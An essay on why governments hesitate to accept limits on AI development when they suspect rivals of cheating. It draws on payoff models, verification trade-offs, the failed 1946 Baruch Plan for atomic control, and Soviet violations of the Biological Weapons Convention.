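# Why governments find it hard to bind themselves to AI rules when they suspect rivals and companies of cheating

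## Why a government hesitates to accept a rule that others may break

Governments are weighing rules that would limit what they, their armed forces and their companies may do with artificial intelligence (AI). These range from modest requirements, such as safety tests before a company releases a model, to bans on the most ambitious work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Much of the opposition to such a ban comes from the worry that rivals would not keep it, rather than from doubt that it would be good if everyone did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the reply of the American Enterprise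 Institute, a Washington think tank, which noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has a road map to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that if America stopped alone, it would give China an enormous advantage.

A government binds itself when it accepts a rule limiting its own conduct, including that of its military and its companies. This is harder than passing an ordinary law. Courts and police enforce a speed limit, so drivers who obey it don't have to chase those who don't, but nobody does that job among states. A government that agrees to hold back on AI has to restrain its own generals, intelligence agencies and firms, several of which may have good reasons to carry on, and find out whether other governments are doing the same. If they aren't, it can only respond alone or with allies, through sanctions, threats or a return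 to the work it gave up. Private companies do much of the work in AI, so a government's promise covers people it does not command and whose laboratories it may not be able to inspect.

Governments are reluctant to accept a limit for three reasons. They may trust their own experts to keep them ahead and so see little to gain from it, they may expect others to cheat, and they may have no good way to check. These reasons overlap in actual disputes, but it is important to know which one matters most, because better inspections won't persuade a government that expects to win. Each reason will be tested against nine cases, four from nuclear, biological and chemical arms control and five from AI.

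### Confidence in one's own experts

Richard Danzig made an early case against relying on a technological lead in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote for the American national security establishment and accepted its reasons for wanting to be ahead of every possible adversary, but argued that superiority "is not synonymous with security". A lead deters attacks but not accidents. Other countries soon copy a new technology, often with lower safety standards, and as the number of interacting complex systems grows, people will lose control of them more often. So success in the race should raise that risk. He concluded that the United States had to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, norms and treaties.

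Danzig wrote years before today's AI models existed, drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks. He conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the risks he described. A confident government can therefore easily dismiss his warning, because its lead is easier to see than the risk of an accident.

There is some evidence on how far officials should trust their own confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90 percent, the statements were true 57 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain across all their estimates. The surveys included no Chinese officials, and they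 collected quick answers that no decision depended on, so they measure intuition rather than policy. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found too little confidence.

The officials were especially prone to believe false statements, which is perhaps more revealing than the size of their errors. This tendency could contribute to two of the obstacles, because an official can be too ready to believe that "our laboratories will stay ahead" and that "the other side is cheating."

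Still, a government's confidence in its own superiority cannot fully explain its hesitation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a confident government should want to obtain that superiority as cheaply as possible. Racing is expensive, so there should be some agreement it would prefer to racing.

### Trust dilemmas and prisoner's dilemmas

How the expectation of cheating affects a government depends on what it would do if it were sure its partner would comply. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing, and the numbers below represent what each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

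| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself, the other races | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other restrains itself | 3 | 5 |

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and races only because it fears the other will race. In this example, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side and mutual racing is worth 2. Racing while the other side restrains itself is worth 3, perhaps because a lone racer can still lose control of what it builds, and restraint while the other side races is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better only if p exceeds 2/3. Two governments that both want the deal can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that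 the other will restrain itself.

Now suppose that checks let a state which holds back discover the other's cheating with probability d, in time to resume its own work and raise its payoff from 0 to 2. Restraint is then worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), and it beats racing when p/(1 − p) exceeds 2(1 − d). If d is 0.75, p need only exceed 1/3, because checks reduce the loss from wrongly trusting the other side, even though they make it no more trustworthy.

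If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Without checks, cheating is the better choice at every value of p, so even a government certain of its partner's good faith would gain by it. Only the prospect of discovery can change that, so checks have to deter cheating here, whereas in a trust dilemma they reassure. Suppose the partner detects cheating with probability q and responds, leaving the cheater with 2. Cheating on a partner who keeps the deal then has an average payoff of 5 − 3q, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint when q exceeds 1/3.

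Governments still need trust even when deterrence is good. At q = 0.75, cheating on a restrained partner is worth only 2.75, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Both sides can hold back, but each will still race if it expects the other to. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar result from a much fuller model of a pause between two AI powers. The pause can hold if the monitoring that deters a secret advance costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But racing on both sides is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone.

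People who disagree about which of the two games describes the contest over AI mostly disagree about payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) The paper measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how intense the rivalry is, so pausing always makes a state less secure if the rival carries on. But the formula leaves out disasters that strike both sides, on the ground that defeat is the more immediate danger, and the prisoner's dilemma more or less follows from that omission.

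In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise of those who want to race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing ruinous. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's democracy. In their payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a state should hold back, even without verification, if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is better than one in nine.

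They also give an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one and that either loss of control or Chinese dominance will follow, outcomes they regard as equally bad. The leaders would build it because they consider that less risky. But the example holds the 20 percent fixed, and an agreement would aim to lower it.

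Roussel and colleagues let the payoffs vary. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the gain from winning. If it is bad enough, both states pause even if they don't trust each other. If it is less bad, they may face a trust dilemma, or both may race, which is most likely when they are almost level. It is also possible that the leader pauses and the laggard races. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Governments act on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, so if both changed their minds, one dilemma could turn into the other without any change in the technology. Roussel and colleagues think views are changing, but they rely heavily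 on expert statements and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence of what leaders believe.

The arithmetic above also assumes that a government will act when it discovers cheating. Sceptics of arms control reject this assumption. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process. Another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that China takes the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding enforcement, and that AI rules would probably handicap the United States more. If this is right, d and q should count only the violations that a government both finds and responds to, and they could be low even with excellent satellites. An analysis on the security website War on the Rocks is more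 hopeful, arguing that states have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

A government's hesitation also depends on how far ahead a cheater could get before anyone responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on checks built into AI chips, argues that verified agreements are likely to be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

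### What inspectors see besides cheating

Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party is keeping a rule. A state can gather some of this evidence without the other side's consent, using satellites, seismometers and other tools that diplomats call national technical means. Other evidence requires the watched state to cooperate by admitting inspectors or letting them install cameras and instruments. In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty demands access to a suspected site at short notice. Under managed access, the host may shield secrets unrelated to compliance. No combination of these methods gives certainty, so governments look for adequate verification, which leaves no more doubt than they decide they can accept. How much they can accept depends largely on the risk of breakout, a sudden or secret move past the limit to gain a lead before others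 can respond.

States seldom let rivals inspect them anywhere at any time, although such access would expose cheating at once and remove the need for trust. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse it, even in a world that spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016 alone, because access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missile also learns about the base, its defences and whatever else it houses. Inspectors sometimes gather such information deliberately. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly tolerated.

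Coe and Vaynman turn the argument into a model with two thresholds. Monitoring has to reach a minimum, or the state under inspection will find cheating worth the risk. It also must not exceed a maximum, or the inspecting state will learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Surprisingly, the model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the victim's response.

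Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden such work before, so the lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them. In 2002 they concluded, based almost entirely on assumption, that the programmes were still running.

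The Iraq case fits the theory, but the model assumes that monitoring can miss cheating and never raise a false alarm. In Iraq, the error that mattered was a false alarm, and the officials in the NATO surveys leaned toward that kind of error.

Between the world wars, the same trade-off determined which weapons states could limit. Britain resisted the inspections that comprehensive limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement covered only battleships and other capital ships, which spies could track without inspections.

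Engineers can partly ease the trade-off. An information barrier, for example, is a device that lets inspectors check a narrow fact about an object such as a nuclear warhead without seeing its design. But the host has to believe that the device collects nothing more, and the inspecting state may have to reveal how the device works to prove this.

### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off depends a good deal on the technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who in 2023 compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. All were to some degree dual-use, meaning they served civilian as well as military purposes, so a banned activity could look like a permitted one.

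Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology high or low on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. They judged it by a technology's physical features, how people develop it, how it is deployed, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. They scored it separately for each, based on the technology's range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. Inspectors have to look closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look reveals a great deal.

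The comparison covers 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. Five involved technologies that were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached only one agreement on these, the ban on biological weapons, and it had major verification problems. They did better with technologies that had only one of the two difficulties. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without inspections. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, and many governments have allowed inspections.

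Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space facilities, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

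These findings deserve some caution because the sample is small, the scales have only two levels, and the scholars who proposed the theory also assigned the scores, though they published their criteria. They also left out politics to isolate the effect of technology.

AI is not among the 24 technologies in the comparison, which covers weapons and the platforms that carry them but not technologies that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still forecast that AI will join the worst group. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, because any difference will be in the code, and they expect AI to be used so widely in the armed forces and the economy that no state will want to open it to a rival. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technology rather than whether they possess it, although governments could then respond only after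 the damage was done.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but dispute it for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence because it does not yet exist. A state could also run its military AI on other machines, so inspectors at the training site would learn little about it.

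The point about size seems stronger than the point about separateness. A satellite can find an enormous data centre but cannot show what is running inside, and, as Gan notes, an AI company uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. The models most likely to lead to superintelligence are also sold as commercial products long before they reach it, so it is doubtful that such a project would stay out of the economy until it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or reach superintelligence with far less computing power.

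## The American atomic monopoly and the 1946 plan for international control

In August 1945 the United States, the only country that could make atomic bombs, dropped two on Japan. Within a year it had offered to hand the technology to an international body. The offer failed, possibly because American leaders trusted their experts to keep the country ahead for so long that they saw little need to compromise. The case is a good test of that explanation because several people involved wrote down how long they thought the lead would last.

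### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed a month later. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out what America should propose. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who had overseen wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Acheson left the technical work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the other consultants about atomic energy and wrote much of their report, which appeared in March 1946.

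The consultants thought a promise not to build bombs, backed by inspection, would fail, although many people expected such an agreement. Wu (1972) explains their reasons in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. Most of the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel also lead towards a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. Inspection would take a great many highly trained people, and they would fall behind the science unless they did their own research. Countries running their own plants would also keep suspecting one another, which would tempt them to start secret work.

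The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries and the reactors that make plutonium. Governments could still operate power stations, using fuel from the Authority. Inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions, because having its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it wanted the ore for. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the military and civilian uses of atomic technology were hard to distinguish physically, so the consultants tried to create a legal distinction.

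The consultants also planned for the arrangement's possible collapse by having the Authority spread its plants among countries, so that no state would end up with all of them. They estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and other countries could go to war with it in the meantime. A weaker part of the plan was "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a highly speculative idea that history has not borne out, and Groves and some scientists criticised it soon after the report came out.

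The consultants wrote little in their first draft about when America would give up its bombs, and Acheson's committee made them add a section on stages. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its army home while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so a transfer in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson wanted the early stages to show whether other governments would keep the rules. The consultants thought it was bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, but they reluctantly gave in. The final text let the American government decide when bomb production would stop.

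President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He left more of the mining to private companies, under the Authority's control, and added swift penalties for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this as unworkable. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, their version relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch thought this made it a mere warning device, and that the warning might be as short as three months. Truman sided with him, and Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946.

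### Why each side saw a trap in the other's timetable

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Committees would then work out how to check compliance, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so under Gromyko's plan it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviets themselves recognised that nothing guaranteed the second agreement, which would set up checks. When they offered details, they accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and proposed almost nothing about hidden ones. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm.

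The Soviet objection to the order of steps in Baruch's plan was just as reasonable. The plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, which would have shown the Americans where Soviet ore lay and how far Soviet atomic work had progressed. By then the Americans would have given up little, and they could have kept making bombs or left the deal with a better list of targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why America should go on making bombs during most of the transition. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

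This is an especially severe case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their country's existence. Negotiators might have paired each Soviet disclosure with an American concession, such as a halt in bomb production during the survey. But the Americans could have resumed production later, while the Soviets could not have taken back information about where their mines were. The Americans never offered more than a pledge to destroy their bombs once effective safeguards were in place.

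The two delegations spent much of their time on the veto, a less important issue. Acheson and Wallace both saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote, and Wu cites a former State Department official who thought the Americans had missed a chance to find out which ones. By then the plan had stalled. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission had voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and the talks dragged on until November 1949.

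### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American forecasts had varied enormously.

| Who made the forecast | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Within four years, so by 1948 |
| Groves | May 1945, and usually from November 1945 | In about 20 years, so around 1965 |
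| "Pincher", an American war plan | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Bush and Conant's forecast of the first Soviet test was about a year too early, and Groves's was about 16 years too late. Conant called Groves's figure "highly unsafe" at the time. Other atomic scientists also warned the government, in reports of November 1944 and June 1945, that the Soviets would have a bomb within a few years. The CIA had far more time to gather evidence than any of them, yet weeks before the test it still put the most probable date four years away. Some officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme for detecting Soviet tests. By contrast, about 60 percent of Americans in an October 1947 poll wrongly thought Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

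Groves was wrong about the Soviets' access to uranium ore. He had worked to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the Americans and their allies controlled 97 percent of its output. He believed the Soviets had only poor ore, which they could not use quickly without a revolution in extraction. They found better supplies, many in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia.

He also thought little of Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile, and analysts assumed that the Soviets could not work on several parts of a bomb at once. But a poor country can do a lot if its ruler puts one project first. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a rough calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Copying the project at the same cost would have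 taken about 7 percent of one year's output, or less than 2 percent a year over four years.

Spies also helped the Soviets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed them information from inside the Manhattan Project, and Stalin had decided to copy the American method. The American government itself published some useful information in August 1945 in the Smyth report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the expense and set limits on what people could discuss, and he thought the Soviets would learn little from it. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. It is harder to say how much time espionage saved. Herbert York, an American weapons physicist, at first thought it was by far the main reason for the Soviets' speed, but he became less sure after seeing their progress in other fields. He added that anything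 is easier to do once somebody else has shown it is possible.

Some of the government's best experts made nearly correct forecasts, which complicates the claim that leaders overrate their own experts. The government's mistake was to listen to Groves, who controlled the secrets. He treated his evidence about ore as a state secret and did not share it, and he could dismiss critics by pointing to what they did not know. Secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing their case properly.

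The same secrecy hid how small the American lead was. Military planners drew up a war plan in January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

### How far confidence shaped the American terms

Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in early 1946 that the American monopoly would last a long time directly to Groves. Byrnes told Baruch much the same, saying that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. Historians largely conclude that Baruch's team did not try harder for an agreement because they thought they had offered all they safely could, and preferred no deal, which they expected to leave America dominant for decades. In the earlier payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government. A government that expects racing to bring it a 20-year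 monopoly may well value racing at more than that, and then even perfect inspections would not make it prefer a deal.

Truman, however, had said publicly in October 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons for long. Bush, who gave one of the shortest forecasts of how long the monopoly would last, was also among those who insisted on stages. Baruch's demand for penalties that no country could veto owed more to distrust than to the forecasts, since many Americans expected the Soviets to cheat and then use the veto to protect themselves. Wu finds it hard to say how much the forecasts influenced policy, but infers from the course of the talks that they had some effect.

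Confidence in a long monopoly probably had little to do with the order of the stages, because people who expected a short one wanted the same order. It mattered more once the talks were in trouble. Officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1949 would have had a strong reason to look for a compromise in 1946, while those who expected one in the 1960s would have seen less danger in letting the talks fail. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

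### Whether Stalin would have refused any plan

The rival explanation is that no American offer would have worked. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. He did not seem to fear an arms race, because he thought he could catch up or offset the American lead with larger conventional forces. He also firmly opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, and that only very different circumstances could have prevented it, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries.

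This is probably right, so a better forecast in Washington would not have produced a treaty by itself. But historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and even a Soviet leader who wanted a deal might have refused the plan Stalin turned down. Gromyko gave a second reason, that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. In a trust dilemma, even a leader who preferred a deal would race if he believed that. Stalin's refusal of Baruch's terms therefore doesn't show whether he would have refused any plan at all.

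### Overconfidence in war games and among leaders

Experiments can show how common this kind of error is, though they can't reproduce the pressures on a president. Schneider's *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea* describes war games about cyber attacks on nuclear forces. Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ran the games with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. The 580 players worked in teams on a crisis at the edge of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm it or to win. The researchers varied whether a team had a new cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command and communications, and whether its own systems had a similar weakness.

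According to the instructions, nobody could be sure how widely the cyber weapon would work or for how long. Players who had it tended to wish these doubts away and became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. A weakness in their own systems did not create the same immediate pressure to strike first. Schneider reports that the new weapon most affected players with little knowledge of nuclear strategy or training in it. She connects this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a subject tend to overrate themselves because they can't see their own mistakes.

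That finding fits Truman, who had no background in atomic weapons and relied on short briefings, but not Groves, who knew more secrets about the bomb than almost anyone and was further off than Bush or Conant. His error looks more like the illusion of validity, which McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, describes as people's tendency to overestimate how well they can predict an outcome when their information makes a coherent story. The tendency persists even in people who know about it. Employers, for instance, still trust their impressions from job interviews despite plenty of evidence that they are poor guides. Groves had a coherent story, in which a backward country without good ore could not quickly do what had strained American industry.

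McDermott, a political scientist at Brown University, defines overconfidence as being more confident than accurate. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they might be wrong, and they improve only if they get frequent, prompt feedback. Weather forecasters get feedback every day, but someone predicting a rival's first atomic bomb gets it only once, when it is too late to be useful.

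She argues that leaders may be more prone to overconfidence than other people. Success has taught them to trust their instincts, and rulers with few checks on their power tend to surround themselves with loyal people who won't correct them. She also cites a 2006 experiment she co-authored, in which overconfident war-game players were more likely to attack their opponents.

However, she also reviews evidence that people tend to overestimate how well they will do on difficult tasks, yet expect others to do better. If that held for governments, officials facing a hard new technology might overrate their own programme and still fear that a rival was ahead. So a general bias towards overconfidence can't by itself explain why Americans in 1946 were so sure of their lead.

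The effects of confidence also depend on what a government is confident about. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects new military technologies to go through early "hype periods", when people trust them more than their performance justifies. But he also argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He notes that armed forces often adopt new systems slowly and test them strictly, a safeguard that a player in a war game doesn't have.

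There are other reasons not to generalize from players or students to presidents. They play for a short time and nobody dies if they are wrong. Schneider's players also faced a crisis with no good way out, so they had an unusually strong motive to believe in the one new tool on offer. A head of government has staff, rival agencies and time to reconsider, at least outside a crisis. The NATO surveys described earlier are more relevant because they tested actual officials, though not on real decisions. For heads of government, McDermott relies mostly on argument and on examples such as Vladimir Putin's expectation of a three-day war in Ukraine. Such examples show that leaders can make the error, but not how often they make it, because people remember the forecasts that ended in disaster.

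The experiments make the American misjudgement of 1946 less surprising, but they can't establish that leaders generally overrate their side, and they are a poor guide to whether Washington is now misjudging its lead over China in AI. We can learn even less from them about what happens when advisers disagree. McDermott recommends that groups appoint a devil's advocate, but she admits that leaders can easily sideline one. When Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed the attempted rescue of American hostages in Iran in 1980, President Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend. Bush and Conant could have been devil's advocates for Truman, since they had made their nearly correct forecast in September 1944, before he became president.

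## Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 ban

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. A few months earlier its leaders had secretly approved a vast expansion of their germ weapons programme, which ran for about twenty years. A popular explanation is that the Soviets broke the treaty because they thought the Americans were breaking it too, partly because American agents had told them so. If that is right, the Soviets were in a trust dilemma, and better reassurance might have kept them to the treaty. But they may have expected to gain by cheating and to get away with it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

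### How the treaty came to have no inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up offensive biological weapons, whether or not other countries did the same. He was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The Americans destroyed their stocks over the next three years and converted the sites to other work.

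Britain, which had already abandoned its own germ weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Diplomats had until then dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed separating them. It dropped its objection in 1971 and settled the final text with the United States. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, explained in testimony to Congress that the two governments deleted two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

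Each deletion made the other more serious. The treaty allows work with dangerous microbes for protection and other peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had seen the same difficulty with uranium plants, but the new treaty provided no inspectors to judge the purpose of the work. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

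The Americans probably found it easier to accept a treaty without inspections because they had already decided to disarm. The United States would gain if the Soviets kept their promise, and would be no worse off than it was after Nixon's announcement if they broke it.

This reasoning overlooks the risk that a government with a treaty will stop looking for violations. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, argues that Western governments did stop, closing intelligence desks, moving or retiring people who understood the subject, and cutting budgets. Even after anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people, a senior British official still called the threat from biological weapons "nebulous".

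### Who wanted the programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928, before the American one. In late 1971 the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved its expansion. Four prominent scientists had sent the committee a memorandum arguing that molecular genetics could produce advances in weapons that older methods of breeding microbes had not. In slides from a talk, published by CISSM, his research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg calls their motive "parochial". The scientists were competing for money to do molecular genetics, and weapons were a way to get it.

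Three groups kept the programme going: a small circle of senior members of the Academy of Sciences; the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the military part; and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw every Soviet weapon from the building of the factory to the finished product. The Ministry of Defence as a whole was not enthusiastic about the new methods and partly carried on with the old ones. A few people with a strong interest in the work persuaded a leadership that had little reason to refuse them, so it is a little misleading to say that "Moscow" decided it needed these weapons.

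The programme had four main components. Three belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The fourth was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government created in 1974 and that employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people. Together they had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants held production capacity in reserve. If the leadership expected a major war with the United States, it could order these plants to start work, and they could be producing thousands of tons within a year.

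These plants would have been a problem even under a treaty with inspections. The Soviets had been hiding reserve weapons capacity inside civilian factories since the 1950s, and an inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons. The equipment also had civilian uses, and the violation lay largely in what the government planned to do with it. To keep such factories from switching to weapons production, a treaty would have had to limit the capacity itself, which would also have restricted ordinary vaccine and drug production.

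Most of the staff did not officially know what they were working on. Biopreparat's institutes had an "open legend" that they did civilian research, and a "closed legend", for employees who needed to know more, that they worked on defence against germ weapons. Only people with a third level of clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus research institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others must have guessed, and Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only a child could have failed to. When the treaty came into force in 1975, *Pravda* reported it but did not print the first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons.

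### Defectors and denials

Western governments had some warning. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that such complaints were harming the treaty and destroying détente, the policy of easing tension between the two blocs. American intelligence agencies understood the programme poorly until the early 1980s, and even then the US government was far from having proof.

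The Soviet leadership reconsidered the programme before anybody exposed it. Politburo papers show that by November 1986 the leadership was discussing what it called "Special Problems". Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet sites, so the Politburo drew up a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons within 18 months. The military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout. The plan was to remove the most incriminating evidence and keep the rest, but the prospect of inspections under another treaty had led the Soviets to plan the destruction of weapons that the biological treaty had already banned for eleven years.

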